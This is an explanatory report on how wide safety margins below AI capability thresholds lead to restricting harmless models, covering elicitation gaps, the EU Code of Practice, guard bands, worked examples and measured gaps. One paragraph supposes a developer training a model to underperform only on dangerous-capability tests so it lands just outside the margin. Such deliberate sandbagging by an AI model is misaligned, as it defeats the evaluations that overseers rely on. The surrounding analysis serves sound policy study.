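# The costs of over-inclusion when AI capability thresholds carry wide safety margins

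## What is a capability margin, and how does it catch models that are not dangerous?

A capability margin is the gap between the level of ability at which an advanced AI model becomes dangerous and the lower level at which safety duties begin. Developers test these models, usually before release, for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Under company policies and some public rules, a model that tests as dangerous must have stronger safeguards or stay off the market. Because tests can miss part of what a model can do, these duties may begin some way below the dangerous level. The margin is meant to catch dangerous models that test low, but it also catches models that would never have become dangerous. The cost of over-inclusion is the burden of restricting those harmless models, which falls on their developers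 and on the people who would have used them.

The red line is the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. OpenAI draws one at the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Anthropic's 2025 policy drew a similar line at significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The independent evaluator METR collected these passages in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies then published. OpenAI's wording is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models and tools already available. Developers measure this risk from different starting points, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points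 out, so the same model can look close to the red line at one company and far from it at another.

A red line in this sense marks a capability, which is only a rough guide to harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that harm also depends on how many malicious people want to use a model, how able they are and how well society has prepared. They add that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe but neglect how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict. A red line set too low would burden harmless models even without a margin, and this problem is easily confused with that of too wide a margin.

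### The elicitation gap and the trigger line

A test result shows what the testers managed to get out of a model in the time they had. A determined user may get more by training the model further on their own material, connecting it to other software, or letting it use more computing power on each problem. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers got out of the model and what such a user could get, now or later. The gap can grow after release because people keep finding better ways to use a model, even if the model itself stays the same.

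Subtract the margin from the red line and the result is the trigger line, the test result at which duties begin. Call the red line *R*, the margin *m*, the test result *S* and the elicitation gap *g*. Duties begin when *S* ≥ *R* − *m*. The model is in fact dangerous when *S* + *g* ≥ *R*. These two conditions can come apart in two ways:

- Over-inclusion: the model reaches the trigger line, but its full capability stays below the red line. This can happen only when the gap is smaller than the margin (*g* < *m*).
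- Under-inclusion: the model stays below the trigger line, but its full capability reaches the red line. This can happen only when the gap is larger than the margin (*g* > *m*).

The elicitation gap varies from model to model, and nobody knows its size when a model is tested. If the gap were known and the same for every model, a margin of exactly that width would catch every dangerous model and no others. Because it varies, a margin wide enough for the models with the largest gaps is too wide for all the others.

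On an invented scale from 0 to 100, a red line at 80 and a margin of 15 put the trigger line at 65. A model that scores 70 has tested below the dangerous level, but the duties still begin. Three quite different models could have received that score.

| What is true of the model | Test result | Full capability today | Full capability after later improvements | Wrongly caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
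| It never reaches the red line | 70 | 74 | 77 | Yes |
| It reaches the red line only with later improvements | 70 | 74 | 83 | Depends on whether the duties could have waited |
| It already reaches the red line but tested low | 70 | 82 | 88 | No |

Only the model that never gets past 77 is certainly caught wrongly. The margin exists to catch models like the one already at 82. The model that will climb from 74 to 83 is harder to judge. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could perhaps have released it freely and added safeguards as the new techniques appeared. If it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, the developer cannot recall it and can act only before release. Counting false alarms by what each model could do on its release date would include this model, and so overstate over-inclusion.

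A developer who withholds a model caught by the margin, or puts strong safeguards around it, also keeps it from the determined users who would have shown how large its elicitation gap was. Tighter restrictions therefore make it harder to learn whether the model needed them.

### Margins in the EU Code and in company policies

The clearest public requirement for a margin is in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (the EU Code), published in July 2025. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most advanced models. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary code. Under its Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability for each risk, with at least one tier above any the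 model has reached. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

The measure requires the margin to suit the risk in question and to allow for limits, changes and uncertainties in three areas. The first is the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment. The second is the assessment itself, because testers may have elicited too little of the model's ability, or similar assessments may have a poor record. The third is the safeguards, which users may bypass, disable or repurpose.

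The measure doesn't give a number, formula or unit for the margin. Its mention of past accuracy suggests a provider could calculate one by checking how much more users eventually got out of earlier models than the tests had. But signatories may describe their margin in words. The Code's margin is also broader than a capability margin in the strict sense, because it covers failing safeguards as well as the elicitation gap, which is made up of weak elicitation and later capability gains. A provider who doubts its safeguards could therefore widen the margin even if it fully trusts its tests.

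Under Measure 4.2, signatories may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first take steps that may include keeping the model off the market, restricting or withdrawing it, adding safeguards, and assessing it again. The same applies if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, which amounts to a second margin, measured in time. A model caught by either margin may reach the market on schedule with better protection, or late, or never, and the harm from catching it wrongly differs enormously between those outcomes.

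This wording does not appear to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still offers the version of 10 July 2025 and mentions no revision. The law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, expects the AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing these rules, to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review would come by the summer of 2027. Two pieces of new guidance cover other matters and do not specify how wide the margin should be. The first concerns clauses in some company policies that let the company go further with a model when competitors deploy potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office told signatories at a meeting in July 2026 that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright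 obligations*. The second, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), came out in October and covers who inside a company answers for risk.

Enforcement did change. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, but it has to judge providers partly by their own definitions. Martino Lena (2026) describes this weakness for frontier safety in general in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds the same weakness in biology, where providers have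 considerable discretion over how they evaluate a risk and results are hard to compare. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, criticises basing the most demanding duties on what providers declare about themselves.

The provider chooses the margin and bears much of the burden if it is too wide. This is a reason to expect narrow margins in practice, whatever the Code permits, although the prospect of a fine encourages wider ones. The Code also applies only to providers that sign it. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, both known for open-weight models, are not on the list.

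Some company policies have something very like a margin without using the word. Meta's framework, in the passages that METR reproduces, has a "High" tier for models that give significant help towards a catastrophic scenario but do not make any such scenario possible. Meta's rule is not to release such a model until safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. The whole tier lies below Meta's red line, so it works as a margin, and it is a serious constraint for a company that wants to publish weights. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, reserves its "advanced" safeguards for models that are approaching a significant capability threshold. The quoted policy does not specify how near a model must be to count as approaching.

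These margins also can't be compared with one another, because the red lines differ. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared how three companies handle cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect from it, so a model can cross the first without crossing the second. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. For biological weapons, they tried to derive a common numerical minimum from expected harm and concluded that the evidence was insufficient. This seriously hinders any attempt to quantify the margin, since a margin is a distance from the red line, and nobody has yet given the red line in biology a defensible numerical position.

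Other industries do state such distances. Koessler and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million, a hundredfold gap. Between these limits, the approach common in safety regulation requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Nuclear regulators can write rules this way because they have usable estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues judge that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

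### Laws that use compute instead

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier models (models at or near the highest general capability of their time), determine which developers they cover by the amount of computation used in training and the developer's revenue. Neither law contains a capability margin, because test results don't affect whether a model is covered. Both define a catastrophic risk by its outcome, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. They leave developers to work out how capable a model must be to pose such a risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their own capability thresholds, possibly in several tiers. A developer may choose to build a margin into those tiers.

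The European system also starts with a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the EU Code, with its capability tiers and margin, applies only above that threshold. Developers can calculate training compute before there is a finished model to test, and the figure is hard to dispute. But Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, one step further from harm than capability is. They would use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and base decisions about extra safeguards on capability tests.

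Compute thresholds and capability margins also misclassify different models. A compute threshold catches a very large model with no skill in biology and misses a smaller one that has it. Lowering the threshold brings in models from smaller training runs regardless of what they can do, whereas widening a capability margin brings in models of any size that tested a little further from the red line.

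### Why most of the evidence is borrowed

Hardly anyone has observed what a capability margin costs. The AI Office has been able to enforce the European rules for only four months. Under Measure 7.2, signatories must describe their margins in reports to the Office, but the public gets at most a summary, because the Code (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, web edition) asks signatories to publish summarised versions only "as necessary". The American laws have no margin. Most of the available figures therefore come from compute thresholds, companies' voluntary decisions and older regulated industries, and how informative they are depends on the type of cost.

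Compliance is the most direct of these costs. It covers the testing, paperwork, security and safeguards that a caught model requires. Borrowed estimates work fairly well for a single duty, since a security audit costs the same whether compute or a test result triggered it. They work badly for the total, because an estimate for the whole regime includes many costs that the margin doesn't cause. For example, a signatory of the EU Code must carry out a full risk assessment before placing any covered model on the market, whether or not there is a margin. The margin adds only the further safeguards, delays and repeat assessments that follow when a model lands between the trigger line and the red line.

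A second drawback is that developers may delay or abandon open-weight releases. The evidence for this is mostly company decisions, and a company may keep its weights private for commercial reasons unrelated to a margin. The remaining drawback is weaker competition, if the duties burden small developers more than large ones or keep newcomers out. The longest records of this effect come from other industries, where both the products and the rules are different.

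The number of wrongly caught models transfers worst of all. A tally of models trained with more than 10^25 operations shows how many large training runs there have been, but not how many of those models tested just below a red line or how many would have stayed there.

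## How does the number of wrongly caught models grow as the margin widens?

Nobody has counted wrongly caught models, but we can use arithmetic to show how their number grows with the margin. A wider margin catches models that tested further below the red line, and these are less likely to be dangerous. Each extra point of width therefore prevents less harm than the last, while still catching more harmless models. Past some width, widening the margin further does more harm than good. That width depends on how much elicitation gaps vary and on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one.

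### The decision for one model, and for many

Suppose a model tests *d* points below the red line (in the earlier notation, *d* = *R* − *S*). It is dangerous if its elicitation gap *g* is at least *d*, and the margin catches it if *d* is at most the margin's width, *m*. Testers know *d*, and whoever writes the rule chooses *m*, but nobody knows *g*.

The best anyone can do is estimate how often gaps are that large. Write *p*(*d*) for the chance that a model's gap is at least *d*. Catching a model at distance *d* is then a mistake with probability 1 − *p*(*d*), and letting it through is a mistake with probability *p*(*d*). Adding these chances up over all models gives two expected totals:

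- Wrongly caught models: the sum of 1 − *p*(*d*) over every model with *d* ≤ *m*.
- Missed dangerous models: the sum of *p*(*d*) over every model with *d* > *m*.

Widening the margin moves models out of the second sum and into the first, so the number of wrongly caught models can only rise and misses can only fall.

### Guard bands in measurement science

Factory inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. Because their instruments are imperfect, they check whether a product meets its limit by holding the measured value to a stricter one. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also known as JCGM 106, calls the strip between the two limits a guard band. A capability margin is a guard band for AI models. With a given production process and instrument, a stricter limit lowers the chance that a bad item passes (the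 consumer's risk) and raises the chance that a good item fails (the producer's risk).

The guide gives the example of a machine that makes resistors, of which 90 in 100 meet the specification. The inspector uses a fairly good meter and a guard band a tenth as wide as the permitted deviation. On average, 84 of the 100 resistors pass, and only one of those is bad. Even with this narrow guard band, seven of the 16 that fail (44%) are good. In another example, a maker of ball bearings wants to cut the share of bad bearings that reach customers from 4.2% of output to 0.1%. With a guard band wide enough to do this, the maker also scraps good bearings amounting to about 7.5% of output.

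A guard band can also be placed on the other side of a limit. By the guide's calculation, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h when using a typical radar. The band protects whichever side would suffer more from a mistake. A capability margin rests on the judgement that missing a dangerous model is the worse error, which measurements can't establish.

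The comparison with AI is close but imperfect. The guide assumes that inspectors have already corrected any known bias in the instrument, so the remaining errors fall on both sides. Capability tests, however, mostly underestimate what a model can do. Part of a capability margin therefore corrects for the average underestimate, and only the rest protects against unusually large ones. An engineer can also remeasure a doubtful resistor with a better meter, but AI has no such reference instrument, so nobody can recheck the rejected models and count those wrongly caught.

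### A worked example

The figures below are hypothetical. Suppose elicitation gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5. Determined users then get 5 points more out of a typical model than the testers did, and about one model in 44 has a gap above 15 points. Suppose also that there are ten models at each of five distances below the red line: 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 and 22.5 points.

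The chance that a model is dangerous is 69% at the nearest distance, then falls to 31%, 6.7%, 0.6% and 0.02% as the distance grows. On average, between ten and eleven of the fifty models are dangerous.

| Margin (points) | Models caught | Wrongly caught | Dangerous models missed | Extra harmless models caught per extra dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.7 | – |
| 5 | 10 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
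| 10 | 20 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 15 | 30 | 19.3 | 0.06 | 14 |
| 20 | 40 | 29.3 | 0.002 | 160 |
| 25 | 50 | 39.3 | almost 0 | 4,300 |

Widening the margin from 5 to 10 points catches about two harmless models for each additional dangerous one. The step from 10 to 15 catches about 14 for each, and the step from 15 to 20 about 160. Beyond 10 points, the number of wrongly caught models grows steadily, by nine or ten with each step, because almost every model in that range is harmless. The ratio in the last column rises so steeply because there are hardly any dangerous models left to catch.

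Widening the margin from 15 to 20 points catches nearly ten more harmless models and practically no more dangerous ones. An overall false-alarm rate hides this. In total, the 20-point margin catches 29.3 harmless models and 10.7 dangerous ones. That is fewer than three harmless models for each dangerous one, which can seem acceptable when the danger is serious. Anyone judging a margin therefore also needs to know how many harmless and dangerous models its last few points add.

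### Where to stop widening

Suppose a duty costs *C* for each model it applies to, and averts harm worth *A* if the model is dangerous. Catching a model at distance *d* costs *C* for certain and saves *p*(*d*) × *A* on average, so it is worthwhile as long as *p*(*d*) is greater than *C*/*A*. The chance of danger falls with distance. The margin should therefore widen until the chance of danger at its edge equals *C*/*A*:

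*p*(*m*) = *C*/*A*

If the harm averted by applying the duty to a dangerous model is 100 times the cost of applying it to any one model, the margin should stop where one model in 100 is dangerous. At that point, the margin catches 99 harmless models for each dangerous one, and the total cost of the duty for those 100 models equals the harm averted.

When gaps are normally distributed, the best margin is the mean gap plus *z* standard deviations, where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *C*/*A*. In the example, the best margin is about 11.4 points when *A*/*C* is 10, 16.6 points when it is 100 and 20.5 points when it is 1,000. Raising *A*/*C* from 10 to 1,000 adds only about nine points to the margin, but it triples the number of wrongly caught models, from 10.0 to 29.3. If gaps really followed a normal distribution, rough estimates of *C* and *A* would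 be enough, which helps because both are hard to value in money.

The spread of the gaps deserves more attention than their mean because, at a ratio of 100, adding one point to the standard deviation widens the best margin by 2.3 points, while adding one point to the mean widens it by one.

Under the same rule, a developer could have a strong incentive to choose a narrow margin, because most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to the developer. If the true ratio is 1,000 and the developer expects to bear a hundredth of the harm, its own ratio is 10. It will choose a margin of 11.4 points, where society would want 20.5. In the example, the narrower margin misses 0.7 dangerous models on average, while the wider one misses practically none.

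*C* also depends on the duty. A repeat assessment is much less burdensome than keeping a model off the market, so if both avert similar harm, the assessment should begin further from the red line. A single trigger line for all duties will be too far from the red line for the more burdensome ones or too close to it for the rest.

The choice of *C*/*A* is partly a question of values. OIML leaves the width of a guard band to an economic analysis outside its guide. For AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable and using that level to help set capability thresholds. This means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of this. Under the stopping rule, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster counts as exactly a thousandth as bad as the disaster. Many people would give up more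 than that to avoid a catastrophe, so they would want a wider margin.

### Over-inclusive rules in law and economics

Legal economists study the same trade-off in law. A speed limit penalizes a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road, but not a reckless one who stays just under it in fog. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) is an early economic study of how to write such rules, and a survey on FindLaw cites it on the effects of making rules more or less precise.

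A rule based on a simple indicator is easy to apply but fits many cases badly. A broad standard, such as "do not release an unreasonably dangerous model", could in principle fit every case, but someone has to judge each one, and developers can't tell in advance whether they comply. More precise rules fit better but are harder to write, learn and apply. Refining a rule is worthwhile only until the added burden outweighs the harm from the mistakes it would prevent, so even a well-made rule will catch some harmless conduct.

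Changing the width of a capability margin reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas a more precise test reduces both. In an OIML example with no guard band, an instrument five times as accurate cuts false rejections from about 1.5% to 0.07% and false acceptances from about 0.1% to 0.04%. If better testing halved the standard deviation in the AI example to 2.5 points, the best margin at a ratio of 100 would shrink from 16.6 to 10.8 points. Wrongly caught models would fall from 19.3 to 10.0, and misses from 0.06 to 0.01. Whether the better testing is worthwhile depends on its price.

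Compute thresholds are a very imprecise rule of the same kind. Heim and Koessler (2024) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a low threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive, because nobody knows how much risk goes with a given amount of training compute. The chance that a model is dangerous falls only gradually below a compute threshold, so no threshold cleanly separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

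People also adapt to rules. The FindLaw survey describes taxpayers who build complicated schemes to get around simple provisions. A developer who knows the trigger line could stop trying to draw more out of a model once its score came close, or train it to do worse only on the test. Models would then bunch just outside the margin, with larger gaps between score and true capability than the example assumes. Widening the margin wouldn't prevent this, because the models would bunch outside the new line instead. A developer might instead remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, and then the rule would have worked.

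### What breaks the example

The bell curve makes very large gaps very rare. In the example, only about one model in 30,000 has a gap above 25 points. Such gaps may be more common in reality, for example when a model seems mediocre until someone finds the right way to use it. Under a standard fat-tailed curve (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), scaled to the same mean and standard deviation, about one model in 300 has a gap that large. The best margins then change as follows.

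| Harm averted ÷ cost of duty (*A*/*C*) | Bell curve, standard deviation 5 | Bell curve, standard deviation 10 | Fat-tailed curve, standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 16.6 | 28.3 | 18.1 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 35.9 | 34.5 |

The fat tail hardly changes the best margin when the stakes are moderate. At a ratio of 10, the best margin even shrinks a little, because the fat-tailed curve also puts more models close to the average. At a ratio of 1,000, the tail widens the best margin by 14 points, enough to catch all fifty models, about 39 of them harmless.

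Data would rarely settle which curve is right. Among fifty models, the expected number with a gap above 20 points is 0.07 under the bell curve and 0.35 under the fat-tailed one, so under either curve most samples of fifty would contain no such model. Supporters of a wide margin can fairly say that nobody has ruled out huge gaps. But the same reasoning would justify widening the margin without limit, and if it catches every model, nobody can use it to identify the ones that need attention.

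Another weak point of the example is its assumption that there are ten models at every distance from the line. If there were one at each, a margin of 10 points would wrongly catch one model on average instead of ten. OIML makes the same point about factories, where inspectors have few chances to go wrong if the process seldom produces items close to the limit. The stopping rule doesn't change, because having fewer models reduces false alarms and misses in the same proportion. So two people who expect different numbers of models near the line can agree on the right width and still disagree about whether over-inclusion is a serious problem.

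If very capable models are rare, a model with a middling score is more likely to be a middling model than a very capable one that tested badly. Models with that score will then tend to have smaller gaps between capability and score than models in general, so a margin based on the general gap will be too wide for them.

The most serious fault is that the example treats each model's gap as a separate draw. In practice a new elicitation method may work on many models at once. Take the extreme case in which all fifty models share the same gap, still unknown and still drawn from the same bell curve. With a margin of 10 points the average number of missed models remains 0.7, but the pattern is completely different:

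- Separate gaps: there is a 47% chance of no misses. Otherwise the usual result is one or two.
- One shared gap: there is a 93% chance of no misses. Otherwise at least ten dangerous models get through together.

One such method, letting models work for longer, is already in use. In July 2026, *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that many models scored higher on cyberattack tasks when testers let them use more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Newer models gained the most. Anyone who can pay for the tokens can do the same with every model still available. Because the gains differed a good deal from model to model, real gaps probably lie somewhere between the two cases.

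If ten missed models do ten times the harm of one, clustering does not change the best margin. The margin should be wider if defenders can cope with one dangerous model at a time but not with ten. It should be narrower if a second dangerous model adds little harm once the first is freely available, because a cluster of ten would then be much less than ten times as bad. In each case, clustering makes it harder to judge the margin from experience. With a shared gap, a margin of 10 points would most likely produce no misses, and so would many margins that were too narrow. A regulator who reduced the margin after several years without a miss would be relying on very weak evidence.

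### How large are real elicitation gaps?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured parts of the gap, mostly by testing the same model with a weaker and a stronger method. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 larger token budgets than published tests typically allow. They report these average gains, each with a spread.

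| Benchmark | Token budget, typical → raised | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
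| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

On the mathematics and expert questions, the spread is nearly as large as the gain. On medicine, the gain is close to zero, despite a budget more than 600 times as large. But the average result on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget among ten separate attempts and counted a success in any of them. Part of that rise comes from generous scoring, since a real user would still have to recognise the good answer. Even so, a tester who had tried only longer runs would have concluded that this benchmark had no elicitation gap.

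The gain from a larger budget also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told after each attempt whether it was right, and 8.3 points when it wasn't. A hacker gets this kind of feedback automatically, because an attack either works or fails, while a novice trying to grow a pathogen gets it slowly, if at all. It would therefore be reasonable to expect larger gaps in cyberattack than in biology and to use different margins for the two, but these benchmarks don't directly test whether the gaps differ.

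The cyber evidence suggests large gaps. AISI measured the length of tasks, in skilled human time, that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from roughly two hours to 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Because the newest models gain most, the gap probably grows as models approach the red line. A margin based on older models would then be too narrow near the red line, where it matters most.

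The software around a model can matter as much as its budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general-assistant tasks with three scaffolds, the programs that organise a model's steps and give it tools. The difference between the best and worst scaffold ranged from about 3 to 28 points. The 28-point difference, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, excludes runs that failed because of a software defect, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as wrong answers. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so not all of the difference comes from how the scaffolds organise the work. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

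In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues reported a gap of similar size in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of software problems with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold reached 62.2% with the same model. For a cybersecurity benchmark, their forecasts for January 2026 differed by only 11 points between weak and strong elicitation. They suspect the difference was small because few people had yet tried hard on that benchmark, so the real gap may be larger.

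Older estimates use a different unit, training compute. Heim and Koessler cite work from 2023 which found that improvements made after training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They put compute growth at about fourfold a year, so this equals between one and two years of progress. Nobody can convert this into points below a red line. Benchmark scores can't be converted either, because twelve points in mathematics don't correspond to any definite amount of help with a weapon.

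There is also no agreement on where the gap ends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at what a motivated bad actor could get out of a model with comparable effort. It says that some further improvement is always possible, and that how much effort testers should make is an open question. The gap is smaller for a lone amateur than for a well-funded group, so the width of a margin can't be set without assuming a particular adversary.

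The measured gaps range from almost nothing to nearly 30 points, and developers can now improve the tests that produced them. A tester who knows that a model scores higher with ten million tokens than with one million can use ten million, which removes that part of the gap. But a margin also has to cover the gain from methods nobody has tried. The closest substitute for measuring that gain is the record of past tests' accuracy that the EU Code mentions, but outsiders would struggle to compile one. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of benchmark results did not give the token limit.

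## How many models are caught, and how often has the caution proved unnecessary?

The worked example assumed there were ten models at each distance from the red line. Nobody has published the real distribution, so the nearest substitute is a count of models above a compute threshold.

### Models above the compute thresholds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, to train. It estimates that two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, took more than 10^26. Another 22 probably fall below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they exceed it. The list stops in about mid-2025, so the number is higher by now.

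Many of these estimates are very uncertain. When developers had disclosed enough, Epoch AI's researchers calculated training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the hardware. Otherwise they often inferred it from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tested it on models whose compute they knew. Only nine of the 33 estimates are labelled "high-precision", and ten are labelled "speculative". Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small downward correction would take them off the list.

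The only figures for 2026 are forecasts from the spring of 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected that the total computing power developers use for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. A thousand runs with varied assumptions produced these cumulative totals.

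| By the end of | Models above 10^25: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning ran their model on past years, its ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023. This is limited evidence of accuracy because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. Its median estimate for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25, compared with 24 in Epoch AI's records, but they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

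A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gives a median of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. The estimate falls to about 10 if investment stalls and few developers stay at the frontier, and rises to about 80 if investment surges and many developers compete. For 2030, the same scenarios give a range of 61 to 528. Both forecasts use the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

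These totals don't match the number of models a law would cover. Some of the models never reach the European market, as Kumar and Manning point out, and companies that modify somebody else's large model might also have to comply. Epoch AI's forecast counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 is V3 with further training.

Compute is an even poorer match for a capability margin. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) generate video and are presumably far from any red line in biology. Conversely, a developer can use tools and further training to give a model new abilities while adding little to its compute. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent belongs to the same family as its earlier model o3, but OpenAI applied its stricter biology safeguards only to ChatGPT Agent.

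A margin catches models in a band just below the line, whereas a cumulative total also includes models far above it. Kumar and Manning come closer to counting such a band by forecasting how many new models each year will come within a given factor of the largest training run to date. Within a factor of ten, the median forecast is 14 to 16 models in every year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% ranges of about 6 to 35. Within a factor of about three, it is six to eight. These figures stay flat while the totals above a fixed threshold keep rising.

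Suppose capability rose in step with compute, and the best models had just reached the red line. A margin spanning a tenfold difference in compute would then contain about 15 new models a year. Some would be dangerous once fully elicited, so fewer would be wrongly caught. After the frontier passes the red line, the models inside the margin come increasingly from developers behind the frontier, and forecasts are least complete for those models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them met its notability criteria.

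### The margin as lead time

A margin can also be expressed in months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. This horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

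If the red line is set at 40-hour tasks and the trigger line at 10-hour tasks, the margin is two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the frontier. A model that tests at exactly 10 hours therefore comes under the duties about that long before the best new models are likely to reach 40.

If better tools and elicitation add one doubling after release, the model reaches 20 hours, still short of the red line, and a successor crosses it instead. In that case, the margin has caught a whole generation of models early. Training compute at the frontier grows about four- to fivefold a year, so it grows two- to threefold in seven months. By Kumar and Manning's forecast, a compute band of roughly that width would contain perhaps half a dozen new models a year.

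Better elicitation can add more than one doubling, so whether a margin of two doublings is too wide or too narrow depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities. In AISI's cyberattack tests, a larger token budget alone added nearly three doublings for the best models. Those tests used an 80% success rate, so the numbers are not directly comparable with METR's. But a developer who tested on the small budget and relied on a margin of two doublings could have cleared a dangerous model.

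A margin also gives less warning when progress speeds up. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 197 days across its whole record, and at that rate two doublings take 13 months. To get 13 months of warning at the current pace, a regulator would have to lower the trigger line in the example from 10 hours to a little over three, which would catch more harmless models.

Analysts know how fast the frontier is moving more precisely than they know where it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were consistently too long or too short. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, more than half the margin in the example.

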